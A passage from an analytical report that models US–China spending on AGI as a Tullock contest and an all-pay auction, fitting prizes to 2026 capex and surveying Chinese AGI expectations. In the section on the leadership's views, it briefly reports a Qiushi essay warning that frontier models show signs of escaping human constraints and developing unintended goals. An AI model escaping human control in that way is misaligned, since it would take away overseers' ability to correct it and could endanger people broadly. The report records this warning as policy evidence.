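| Yearly gain to American GDP | $0.5 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Value of winning on arrival, V (illustration) | $0.27 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
| Chance that AGI arrives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Median date if it does | 2050 | 2031 | 2028 |
| Prize today (illustration) | $0.05 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $4.2 trillion |

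The highest prize is almost 90 times the lowest. The size of the gain accounts for a factor of 20, and the date and likelihood together account for a factor of only about 4. Whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2050, which Americans argue about, therefore matters less to the prize than the size of the gain, at least at this discount rate. Even the high case is far below what Amodei describes, since an extra $52 trillion a year would make V $26 trillion on the same assumptions.

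## What Chinese planners and companies expect from AI

China's central government talks mostly about using AI in the existing economy, while several start-ups say they are trying to build AGI. The large technology companies, which do most of the spending, fall between the two. Very few of them give dates, so the date a race model uses for China is a guess, and anything from 2030 to 2060 is defensible.

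### The government's targets

The clearest official goals come from the AI Plus policy, issued in August 2025 by China's cabinet, the State Council (2025). The "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". AGI is not among these goals. The policy's measures range from scientific research to crop breeding and childcare.

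The targets are easier to reach than they look because the policy's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, computers, cars and wearables. China could get a good part of the way there as people replace their old phones. High adoption is also compatible with any belief about AGI, since a government that expected AGI in 2030 would want its factories and hospitals ready to use it. The same policy supports basic AI theory and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which are useful for both training frontier models and running ordinary services.

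A follow-up policy on manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is even more practical. It calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, and for specialised models covering every industrial sector.

Many American analysts conclude that China focuses on applying AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, and that they talk less about AGI than Americans do. It names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions, and attributes the pattern partly to Chinese companies having fewer chips and less money.

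Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the same contrast as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. In this analogy, the United States is chasing superintelligence (the stag) while China collects practical uses of AI (the hares). But a lone hunter in the game always fails to catch the stag, and an American laboratory may not need Chinese help to build AGI. The analogy works better for building AGI safely, because that may well take both countries.

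"Application-focused" describes Beijing's goals for AI better than its achievements. CSIS finds that surveys of AI use conflict. In a 2024 survey, 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI. Microsoft's 2025 figures, which count people instead of organisations, show use by 15.4% of working-age Chinese and 26.3% of working-age Americans. China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2 million to America's 400,000.

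### How seriously the leadership takes AGI

China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian notes that the same Chinese term could simply mean general-purpose AI when it appeared in 2017. The new plan mentions general-purpose models separately, which suggests that the term now means AGI. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

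Scientists who care about AGI have access to China's top leaders. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng is a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world. The briefing doesn't mean that the leaders agreed with him.

Nobody outside China has found a state AGI project. In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke saw no sign of one on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a believer and a sceptic debate whether China is racing to AGI. The sceptic comes out ahead, mainly because there is no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still thought, in *Superintelligence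 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A secret project is possible, but a very large one would be hard to hide, since outsiders already estimate the size of Chinese data centres from satellite images.

The best evidence that official thinking is changing is an essay by Qing Yuan, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that they could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI rapidly improving AI. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November.

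jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" to mean a looser "burst", and the essay may express the journal's view without signalling a change of policy. The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay on international governance, which also urges countries to leave room for industrial innovation and release AI's value in the real economy.

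Even if the leadership shares the essay's view, it may not see a larger prize in winning the race. Expecting an intelligence explosion is a reason to think AGI would be enormously valuable. But a threat to human survival would harm both countries whoever won, and in the RAND model such a shared harm makes accelerating less attractive.

### What the companies say

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has been more explicit about AGI than any other head of a large Chinese company. In September 2025 he called AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, quotes him to argue that outsiders underestimate Beijing's interest in AGI. According to the foundation, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products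 at scale. This arrangement could support a push for AGI, but it would also suit a government that only wanted better factories.

Tencent sounds more relaxed about the AI race, which its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

Among the start-ups, Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has the most detailed plan. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years concentrating on long tasks, autonomous teams of AI agents, models that train themselves, and safety. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) describes this as putting AGI before quick profits. By November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that builds it, a critical path to AGI (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI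 advances towards AGI*). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that his laboratory was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and coding, natural language, and multimodal models, which handle text, images, and sound.

Other organisations do similar work without mentioning recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian thinks both are attempting recursive self-improvement. Automating research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so both the work and the omission of the term are weak evidence of its beliefs.

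"AGI" can also mean different things in the two countries. Many leading Chinese scientists think that human-level intelligence requires a body, or at least long experience of acting in the physical world. Suppose an American and a Chinese researcher agree that software will do all office work by 2032 and that robots will match human skill by 2045 (both dates are invented). The American says that AGI will arrive in 2032 and the Chinese researcher says 2045, only because they define it differently. A race model calibrated to those two answers would wrongly assume that the researchers disagree about how fast AI will progress.

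Qian also suggests that the emphasis on robots comes partly from a shortage of computing power. A laboratory that can't buy enough chips has an incentive to favour theories that depend less on chips and more on factories, which China has in abundance. If Qian is right, Chinese beliefs about AGI could change once chips become easier to get.

### Who controls the money

A start-up founder's belief in AGI affects national spending only as far as the start-up has money to spend. Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) from a share sale in July 2026 and plans to spend it by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). That is about $2.7 billion a year, equal to 2% of China's 2026 AI capex, and some of it will go to salaries rather than capex.

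The large companies matter far more. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance together account for roughly 70% of this year's estimated Chinese total, assuming the estimate includes ByteDance.

| Group | What it says about AGI | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Central leadership | Explore paths to it, with adoption as the priority | National plans, including 2 trillion yuan over five years for a computing network |
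| Ministries and local governments | Little, as they focus on AI in factories and services | Procurement, grants and subsidies |
| Large technology companies | From "a certainty" (Alibaba) to a "long-term game" (Tencent) | About 70% of AI capex |
| Start-ups | An explicit goal at Zhipu and DeepSeek | At Zhipu, about $2.7 billion a year from the share sale |

CSIS finds that about 80% of the competition for Chinese industrial support is local. A third of supported industries receive help for only one year, so subsidies are a poor basis for a long research programme. These figures cover industrial policy in general, and AI may receive better treatment.

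The state can also influence how companies spend their own money. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as fierce commercial rivals, and says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025. But Beijing has required companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips, and has pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. The leadership's beliefs therefore affect what the large companies can do, even if the companies make the investment decisions themselves.

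The doubling of China's AI capex in 2026 is weak evidence against an application focus. An application-focused company with fast-growing sales would also double its spending, and so would a company that had long wanted more chips and could finally get them.

### What Chinese researchers forecast

A search in December 2026 found only one Chinese-run survey about when AGI will arrive, Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). It reports opinions from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid responses, about 29% worked in AI research or development. The researchers distributed the questionnaire publicly and through WeChat, so the respondents are not a representative sample of Chinese scientists.

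Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", a term that covers both superintelligence and AGI, which they defined as AI that can do everything humans can. Over 76% of the AI researchers and developers surveyed thought strong AI was achievable. The most common answer for when it would arrive was 2050, and the second most common was "after 2120". Among 63 respondents with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, under 5% thought AI that could adapt to its environment would reach human level by 2030, while 21% thought it would not get past the level of a fruit fly.

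Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, but their comparison doesn't support this. In the foreign survey they cite, AI researchers gave 2109 as the date by which strong AI was 90% likely. Zeng and Sun compare this with the 89% of their own respondents who chose any date, including "after 2120". That 89% is the share who expected strong AI at all, so it can't be compared with a date.

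An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), suggests the opposite. It asked AI researchers in 2016 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median Chinese respondent expected this in 28 years, or 2044, and the median American in 76 years, or 2092. But the survey grouped respondents by the country where they had studied as undergraduates, and many of the Asian respondents worked or studied abroad. The results are therefore weak evidence of what decision-makers in China expect today.

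The wording of a question can affect AI forecasts more than the respondent's nationality. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from around the world, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that every human occupation would become fully automatable by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this 69-year gap as a framing effect, since the two questions describe similar abilities. A year earlier, the 50% date for the first question was 2060.

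More recent Chinese statements are too vague to provide a date for AGI. In February 2025 Zeng, who co-wrote the Chinese survey, said the world was still far from AGI, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025). The search found no Chinese survey of AI's economic value.

### Why both sides might misstate their beliefs

In a race model, each country can gain by misleading the other about its prize. In the earlier Tullock example, the prize is worth 2 to the United States and 1 to China. If both sides know this, China's expected gain is 0.11. If China convinces the Americans that its prize is only 0.5, they spend less, and China's expected gain rises to 0.19. The United States, as the favourite, gains by exaggerating its prize instead. If it convinces China that the American prize is 4, China spends less, and the American expected gain rises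 from 0.89 to 1.03.

So the model predicts that the Americans will exaggerate their interest in AGI and the Chinese will play theirs down. This is roughly how the two countries talk. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that official Chinese statements are more cautious than the American debate. We would therefore expect this difference even if both countries privately valued AGI equally. But the calculation assumes that each side believes the other, and a rival that understood these incentives would discount what it heard.

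Companies and laboratories often have a domestic audience in mind when they talk about AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that American companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation, and Graylin notes that laboratories and their investors profit from the story of an AI race. In China, Zhipu's chief executive described his vision of AGI in an interview just before the company sold shares to the public. State-backed laboratories, by contrast, justify AGI research by describing it in AI Plus terms.

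Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, says the AI race is more a struggle to control the narrative than a technological competition, as Yuan (2025) reports in *Song-Chun Zhu*. Censorship makes Chinese statements even harder to interpret. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, outsiders can't tell whether writers, editors or the state left something out.

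### A range for the Chinese prize

The low case uses a median date of 2060, the median in the 2022 worldwide survey. The high case uses 2030, two years after the American laboratories' date, to represent a Chinese founder or executive who largely shares their view. The middle case uses 2040, which is a guess but a reasonable compromise between two estimates. The first is 2037, which we get by taking 2050, the most common answer in Zeng and Sun's survey, and moving it 13 years earlier, as the worldwide date moved between 2022 and 2023. The second is 2044, the date Chinese respondents gave in the 2016 survey.

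The low case sets the chance that AGI ever arrives at 75%, close to the share of Chinese AI researchers who thought strong AI was achievable. A share of people is not a probability, but nothing better is available. The high case uses 100%, based on a literal reading of Wu's statement.

Because there are no Chinese estimates of the economic gain, the table uses Anthropic's three scenarios for the United States and the assumption that China's economy is two thirds as large. As in the American table, 10% of each year's gain depends on winning, the advantage lasts five years, and the discount rate is 10%. In the middle case, the median date is 14 years away, which implies a hazard rate of 5% a year, so the prize is 0.93 × 0.9 × 0.05/(0.10 + 0.05), or about $0.28 trillion.

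| Chinese inputs (illustration) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain to Chinese GDP | $0.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $7.3 trillion |
| Value of winning on arrival, V | $0.18 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| Chance that AGI arrives | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Median date if it does | 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| Prize today | $0.02 trillion | $0.28 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

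The highest prize is about 100 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the economic gain, as in the American table. In the middle cases, the American prize is about 2.6 times the Chinese one. This is the product of a factor of 1.5 from the assumed sizes of the two economies and a factor of 1.75 from the dates.

Assuming a short-lived advantage may represent an application-focused China better than assuming a late AGI date. An official who expects AGI soon, but also expects China to copy it quickly, has little reason to race. If this official uses the middle case's gain and likelihood but expects AGI in 2030, with an advantage that lasts one year instead of five, the prize is about $0.11 trillion. That is less than half the prize for a colleague who expects AGI in 2040 and fears a five-year American lead.

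## Fitting the models to 2026 spending

Rhodium's estimates of 2026 capex, $800 billion for the United States and $139 billion for China, are enough to fit both a Tullock contest and an all-pay auction. They imply that winning is worth $6.3 trillion to the United States and $1.1 trillion to China in the Tullock contest, and $9.2 trillion and $1.6 trillion in the auction. Both models fit the spending equally well, but they predict different outcomes when a country's beliefs change.

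These prizes, and the dates and predictions that follow from them, are illustrations, not published estimates. They treat all capex as race spending and each country as a single player that knows its rival's prize. They also assume that China spent as much as it wanted to, which is doubtful.

The American figure agrees with the latest company guidance. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent over $515 billion by the end of September and expected to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. That leaves $60–80 billion of Rhodium's total for Oracle and everyone else.

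### The Tullock contest

With m = 1 and equal unit costs, each country's chance of winning is its share of the total spending of $939 billion. China's chance is 139/939, or 15%, and the American chance is 85%. As with the bakers, we find each prize by squaring the total and dividing by the rival's spending:

American prize = 939² / 139 = $6,343 billion

Chinese prize = 939² / 800 = $1,102 billion.

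We can check the fit with the equilibrium formula in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*. When unit costs are 1, each player's effort equals total effort × (1 − total effort/that player's prize). For the United States, 939 × (1 − 939/6,343) gives $800 billion, and the formula gives $139 billion for China.

Each country spends about 13% of its prize. After paying for its effort, the United States can expect to gain $4.6 trillion and China only $24 billion.

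The American prize depends heavily on the Chinese spending figure. If China spent $1 billion more, the implied American prize would be about $32 billion lower. In the model, a country with a weak rival can win without spending much, so spending $800 billion implies that it values the prize very highly. If Rhodium left out ByteDance and China is really spending $169 billion, the implied American prize falls to $5.6 trillion.

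### The all-pay auction

In the auction, the favourite spends half of the underdog's prize on average. If $800 billion is the American average, the Chinese prize is $1,600 billion. The underdog's average is the square of its own prize divided by twice the favourite's, so the American prize is

1,600² / (2 × 139) = $9,209 billion.

China's chance of winning is 139/1,600, or 9%.

This fit reproduces Chinese spending in a strange way. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (2023) gives a formula under which China bids nothing with probability 1 − 139/800, or 83%. The other 17% of the time, China spends $800 billion on average, as much as the Americans do. The $139 billion is the average over both cases.

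| Illustrative fit to 2026 spending | Tullock contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| American prize | $6.3 trillion | $9.2 trillion |
| Chinese prize | $1.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| China's chance of winning | 15% | 9% |
| American expected gain | $4.6 trillion | $7.6 trillion |
| Chinese expected gain | $24 billion | zero |

The fit did not use any forecast of who will win, so we can compare the chances it gives with what Chinese developers say. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that Tencent's Yao Shunyu, speaking at the same summit, was very optimistic that the world's leading AI company would be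 Chinese within that time. Lin's estimate is consistent with both fits, so we can't use it to choose between them. It also measures the chance of overtaking a particular company within five years, which isn't the same as winning the race.

The assumption of equal unit costs affects these chances but not the ratio of the prizes. If we use accumulated computing power instead of money, the American lead is about 6 to 1 and China's chance in the Tullock contest is 14%, almost the same as when we use money.

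### Are the prizes too large?

When we built up the American prize from GDP forecasts, the middle case was $0.7 trillion and the high case was $4.2 trillion. The fitted American prize of $6.3 trillion is above the high case. The fitted Chinese prize of $1.1 trillion is between the middle case of $0.28 trillion and the high case of $2.3 trillion.

The most likely reason is that most capex is not race spending. In both contests, the prizes are proportional to spending, so if half of each country's capex pays for itself, both prizes halve and their ratio stays the same.

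Given the middle-case prizes, the Tullock contest predicts race spending of about $145 billion for the United States and $55 billion for China. The remaining 82% of American capex and 60% of Chinese capex would have to pay for itself through ordinary business. That seems more believable than a $6.3 trillion prize because the American cloud companies already have so many orders, although some come from laboratories that are also racing.

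The fitted prizes also depend on the length of the race, because the fit compares each prize with one year of spending, as if the race were decided in 2026. If the race instead took five years of spending at the 2026 rate, the total would be worth 3.9 times as much in today's money at a 10% discount rate, and both prizes would have to grow by the same factor. The ratio of the prizes is therefore much more reliable than either prize alone, at least if the two countries recover similar shares of their capex.

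### Explaining the gap by dates alone

The ratio of the prizes is 800/139, or 5.755, in both contests. Suppose the two countries agree on everything except when AGI will arrive, and each is certain of its date. The prize shrinks by a factor of e^(−rT) over T years, so the gap between their dates has to be

ln(5.755) / r = 1.75 / r.

At a discount rate of 10%, the gap is 17.5 years. If the Americans expected AGI in 2031, the Chinese would have to expect it in about 2048.

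With constant hazard rates, the disagreement has to be far larger. An American median of 5 years makes the prize worth 58% of V today. The Chinese prize must then be worth 58%/5.755 = 10.1% of V. Solving λ/(0.10 + λ) = 0.101 gives a hazard rate of 1.12% a year, or a median of 62 years (about 2088). The median has to be this late because, as before, someone who expects a late arrival still sees some chance of an early one.

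| Discount rate | Gap between known dates | Chinese median, if the American median is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 years | 95 years |
| 10% | 17.5 years | 62 years |
| 20% | 8.8 years | 45 years |
| 30% | 5.8 years | 40 years |

A higher discount rate shrinks both columns, but the Chinese median never falls below 29 years.

Few Chinese companies give dates, and those that do don't give dates like these. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, at a time when Elon Musk was forecasting 2026, according to *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). A gap of eight years explains the whole spending ratio only if both dates are certain and the discount rate is about 22%. The Express Tribune reports that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, thought AI might surpass humans in one or several respects by 2030 but would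 probably fall far short in many others. OpenAI's Sam Altman had just said that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang and Altman clearly disagree, but Zhang's answer doesn't suggest a date in the 2080s.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, doesn't expect AGI to arrive on a single date. When an investor asked whether AGI would arrive without a critical point, he said it would, but that progress would be non-linear because AI speeds up AI research. This exchange comes from Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation of a recording that Liang has not confirmed. If he is right, the value of leading builds up over many years, which a model with a single prize won on one day describes poorly.

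The middle cases have medians of 2031 for the United States and 2040 for China. With constant hazard rates, these dates make the American prize 1.75 times as large as the Chinese one at a discount rate of 10%, and at most 2.8 times as large at any discount rate. Even the widest gap in the evidence, between the American laboratories' 2028 and the Chinese low case of 2060, produces a ratio of only 4.6 at 10%. Dates alone are therefore unlikely to explain the spending gap.

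### A mixture of size and date

With the larger American economy included, the middle cases gave a prize ratio of 2.6. Another factor of 2.2 is missing:

| Reason the American prize is larger (illustration) | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger economy | 1.5 |
| Earlier expected date (2031 instead of 2040) | 1.75 |
| Anything else | 2.2 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.8 |

Several beliefs could explain the missing factor. China might expect a winner's advantage to last 2.3 years instead of 5, think that 4.6% of the yearly gain depends on winning instead of 10%, or put the chance that AGI ever arrives at 41% instead of 90%.

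Chinese executives' statements support this kind of disagreement better than they support very late dates. In *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, an interview with Campbell (2026), Li said he was not even convinced that there would be a single model better than everyone at everything, and that he didn't think about AGI a lot. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

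Liang cares a great deal about AGI. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes it as his "main quest" but notes that he doesn't sound as if he is racing against time. In the Momentum Works transcript, he told investors that model companies would not make windfall profits, because there are many of them and they differ only in time and cost. Someone can therefore believe in AGI, devote a company to it, and still see little money in getting there first, which a race model would represent as a small prize for winning.

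The public evidence on the government is thinner. Gong Ke, a Chinese academic quoted in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, says that the AI Plus policy's omission of AGI reflects a greater emphasis on adoption, not a failure to understand AGI's importance. This emphasis is consistent with a smaller prize for winning, but also with a government that is better at encouraging adoption than at building frontier models.

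Other mixtures fit just as well. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% return. If both countries discounted the future at that rate and were certain of their dates, the nine years between 2031 and 2040 would make the American prize 3.9 times as large. Multiplying by 1.5 for the size of the economy gives 5.8, which leaves nothing to explain. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that treating uncertainty differently can easily remove the missing factor.

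A reasonable guess is that different dates make the American prize about twice as large, and that different views of what winning is worth, together with the larger American economy, make it about three times as large. If race spending is less unequal than capex, the second factor is smaller. At the low estimate of 2.9 for the race spending ratio, the middle-case beliefs already explain almost all of the gap.

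### What happens when beliefs change

Each row of the table shows the effect of one change, with the fitted prizes otherwise held fixed. Both countries know about the change and have time to adjust their spending. The auction figures are averages, and all figures are in billions of dollars.

| Change in beliefs (illustration) | US, Tullock | China, Tullock | US, auction | China, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
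| No change | 800 | 139 | 800 | 139 |
| American prize rises by half | 885 | 103 | 800 | 93 |
| American prize halves | 607 | 211 | 800 | 278 |
| Chinese prize halves | 467 | 41 | 400 | 35 |
| China expects AGI in 2031, not 2040 | 1,136 | 346 | 1,403 | 428 |
| China values the prize as Americans do | 1,586 | 1,586 | 4,604 | 4,604 |

If the American prize rises by half, American spending rises by only 11% in the Tullock contest. The Americans already win 85% of the time, so spending more can't raise their chance of winning by much. China is discouraged and cuts its spending by a quarter. In the auction, average American spending doesn't change, because it depends only on China's prize. China stays out 88% of the time instead of 83%, which lowers its average spending.

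If the American prize halves, the race becomes more even. In the Tullock contest, the Americans cut their spending by a quarter and China raises its spending by half. In the auction, American spending stays the same and China enters twice as often, so China's average spending doubles.

The two contests give much more similar results for a change in China's prize. If it halves, American spending falls by more than 40% in both. For small changes in the prizes, American spending in the Tullock contest rises by 0.3% for each 1% added to the American prize and by 0.7% for each 1% added to the Chinese prize. In the auction, the increases are zero and 1%. If either model is right, American spending is therefore a better guide to how much China wants to win than to how much America does.

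This conclusion is hard to believe for real companies. Microsoft would not cancel a third of its data centres because Beijing had lost interest in AGI, since it has customers waiting for them. The response is so large because the calculation treats all $800 billion as race spending. If we use the middle-case prizes instead, halving China's prize lowers American race spending from about $145 billion to $98 billion, and the other $650 billion or so of capex does not change.

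Spending responds most when China's beliefs move closer to America's. If China adopted only the American date, its prize would rise by 75% and its spending would go up two and a half times in the Tullock contest. If it fully adopted the American valuation, each country would spend about $1.6 trillion in the Tullock contest and $4.6 trillion in the auction.

The auction figure is higher for two reasons. The fitted American prize that China adopts is 45% larger in the auction, at $9.2 trillion instead of $6.3 trillion. Equal rivals also spend more of the prize in an auction, half each compared with a quarter each in a Tullock contest with m = 1. China would have to multiply its 2026 spending by 11 in the Tullock contest and by 33 in the auction. No country could do that quickly, so these figures describe what China would want to spend if it could get the money and the chips.

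Rendall and colleagues think that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea that the two countries are racing takes hold. In the Tullock contest, however, China spends less when it learns that the Americans want the prize more. American talk of a race would therefore lead China to spend more only if it also raised China's own prize, for example by making Chinese leaders more afraid of what a victorious United States would do. If the American prize rose by half, China's would have to rise by only 19% to bring Chinese spending back to $139 billion, and American spending would then reach about $1 trillion.

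China's prize may already be growing for other reasons. Tencent hired a former OpenAI researcher who wants to build AGI, and *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* treats the hire as a sign that Chinese companies are moving closer to the American approach.

### What one year of spending cannot show

Two contests with quite different prizes fit the 2026 figures exactly, so we can't use the figures to determine which contest is right. We also can't use them to tell whether spending reflects beliefs, preferences, or a shortage of money or chips.

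Adding 2025 to the fit helps little, because the spending data are too weak to show whether American companies have become more optimistic. If Chinese companies spent $65 billion in 2025 and American ones $380 billion, the Tullock contest implies that the American prize more than doubled, from $3.0 trillion that year to $6.3 trillion in 2026. With the ten-to-one spending ratio that BOFIT (2026) cites for 2025, the American prize would instead have fallen from $7.9 trillion to $6.3 trillion.

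Using the lower figure for American spending, both countries' spending has roughly doubled since 2025. This counts against the explanation that only the Americans became more excited about AGI, because Chinese spending would then have fallen in the Tullock contest. Either China's prize grew too, or something else changed, such as its access to chips.

Next year's figures could test a version of the model that keeps the American prize fixed. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI capex to reach $193 billion in 2027. With that Chinese spending and an unchanged American prize of $6.3 trillion, the model implies American spending of about $913 billion. Wachter and Wachter project that capex at the five largest firms will grow by 44%, which would take the American total to about $1,155 billion. If both forecasts came true, the fixed-prize version would fail. But if the prizes were allowed to change,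 the model could fit the new figures exactly, by implying that both prizes had risen by over 40% in a year.

Other researchers who calibrate models of AI investment use more data, but not much more. *Power Couple?* (2026) uses three yearly observations for each of the United States, China and the European Union, pairing investment with the scores of each region's best model. Its main source for investment may understate the Chinese figure, so it substitutes its own estimate of $76 billion for 2025, which is 61% of a figure for total Chinese AI investment. With only three observations per region, one substitution can change the calibration a lot.

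Another problem with the auction fit is that it matches averages to a single observation. The American bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and China's prize, so from a single draw of $800 billion we can infer little more than that China's prize is at least $800 billion. A 90% confidence interval for the prize runs from about $0.84 trillion to $16 trillion.

Treating the observed spending as one draw from each side can overturn the conclusion that the United States values the prize more. The likelihood of any pair of positive bids in the auction is proportional to 1/(V1·V2), as long as neither bid is larger than the smaller prize. The 2026 figures are therefore most likely under the smallest prizes allowed, $800 billion for each country. By this method, the United States and China value the prize equally, and China happened to draw a low bid. The 2026 figures are 23 times as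 likely under those prizes as under the $9.2 trillion and $1.6 trillion that we got from matching averages.

Neither method is convincing, because the two countries don't seem to be bidding at random. Chinese spending has grown from year to year, but in the fitted auction China spends nothing five times out of six. Random bidding also makes sense only if the rival can't see the bid before choosing its own, and American companies publish their plans. In January 2026, the four companies in Fitzgerald's table were already expected to spend over $640 billion. If China valued winning at $1.6 trillion, knew that the Americans would spend $800 billion, and could be certain of winning by spending slightly more, it would do so.

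The randomness could instead represent private information. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) notes that in all-pay auctions where the players don't know each other's valuations, each player picks a definite bid rather than randomising. China's $139 billion would then be the bid it chose given its particular prize, and would look random only to rivals who don't know what that prize is. To infer the prize from the bid, we would need to know what each country believed about the other's possible prizes, and capex figures contain no direct evidence about that.

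## Low expectations or a shortage of chips and money

The fitted Chinese prize of $1.1 trillion assumes that China spent as much as it wanted to. If Chinese companies wanted to spend more in 2026 but couldn't get the chips or the money, their spending shows only a minimum for what winning is worth to them. China might value winning as highly as the United States does.

### A contest with a spending limit

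In the Tullock contest with m = 1 and equal unit costs, suppose that China spends $139 billion because it cannot spend more. The American best response depends on China's spending but not on the reason for it, so it is still √(V1 · 139) − 139, with the prize in billions. Setting this equal to 800 gives an American prize of $6.3 trillion, as before.

For China, the equation becomes an inequality. When the United States spends $800 billion and China $139 billion, one more Chinese dollar brings in extra chances worth

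V2 · 800 / 939², or V2 / 1,102.

Without a limit, China would keep spending until its next dollar brought in only one dollar. With a limit, it may have to stop sooner, so we can infer only that its prize, V2, is at least $1,102 billion. If the prize were $2.2 trillion, China's next dollar would bring in $2. If it were $6.3 trillion, the same as the American prize, the next dollar would bring in $5.76, and China would badly want to spend more.

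The two accounts fit 2026 equally well but predict different responses to change. The table assumes that both prizes are $6.3 trillion and that only the limit holds China back.

| Change (illustration, $ billions) | American spending | Chinese spending |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 800 | 139 |
| American prize rises by half | 1,011 | 139 |
| American prize halves | 525 | 139 |
| Chinese prize halves | 800 | 139 |
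| China's limit rises by $50 billion | 906 | 189 |
| China's limit falls by a fifth | 729 | 111 |

The discouragement effect disappears under the limit. China keeps spending all it can even if the American prize rises by half, a change that would otherwise lead it to cut spending by a quarter. Chinese beliefs also have no effect over a wide range, but the limit itself strongly affects both sides. For small changes, each extra dollar China can spend leads the United States to spend about $2.40 more. In this model, export controls that lower the limit therefore save the United States money and raise its chance of winning.

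The American prize is exactly $6.3 trillion only if American companies face no binding limit on their spending. If they too would have spent more without a limit, $6.3 trillion is also a minimum, and the ratio of the prizes could be almost anything.

It also matters whether China is short of money or chips. If chip prices rise, a company with a fixed budget buys fewer chips. A company that can get only a fixed number of chips pays more for them, so its capex rises although its effort does not. Chinese spending could therefore grow in a year when Chinese laboratories gained no computing power.

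### Access to chips

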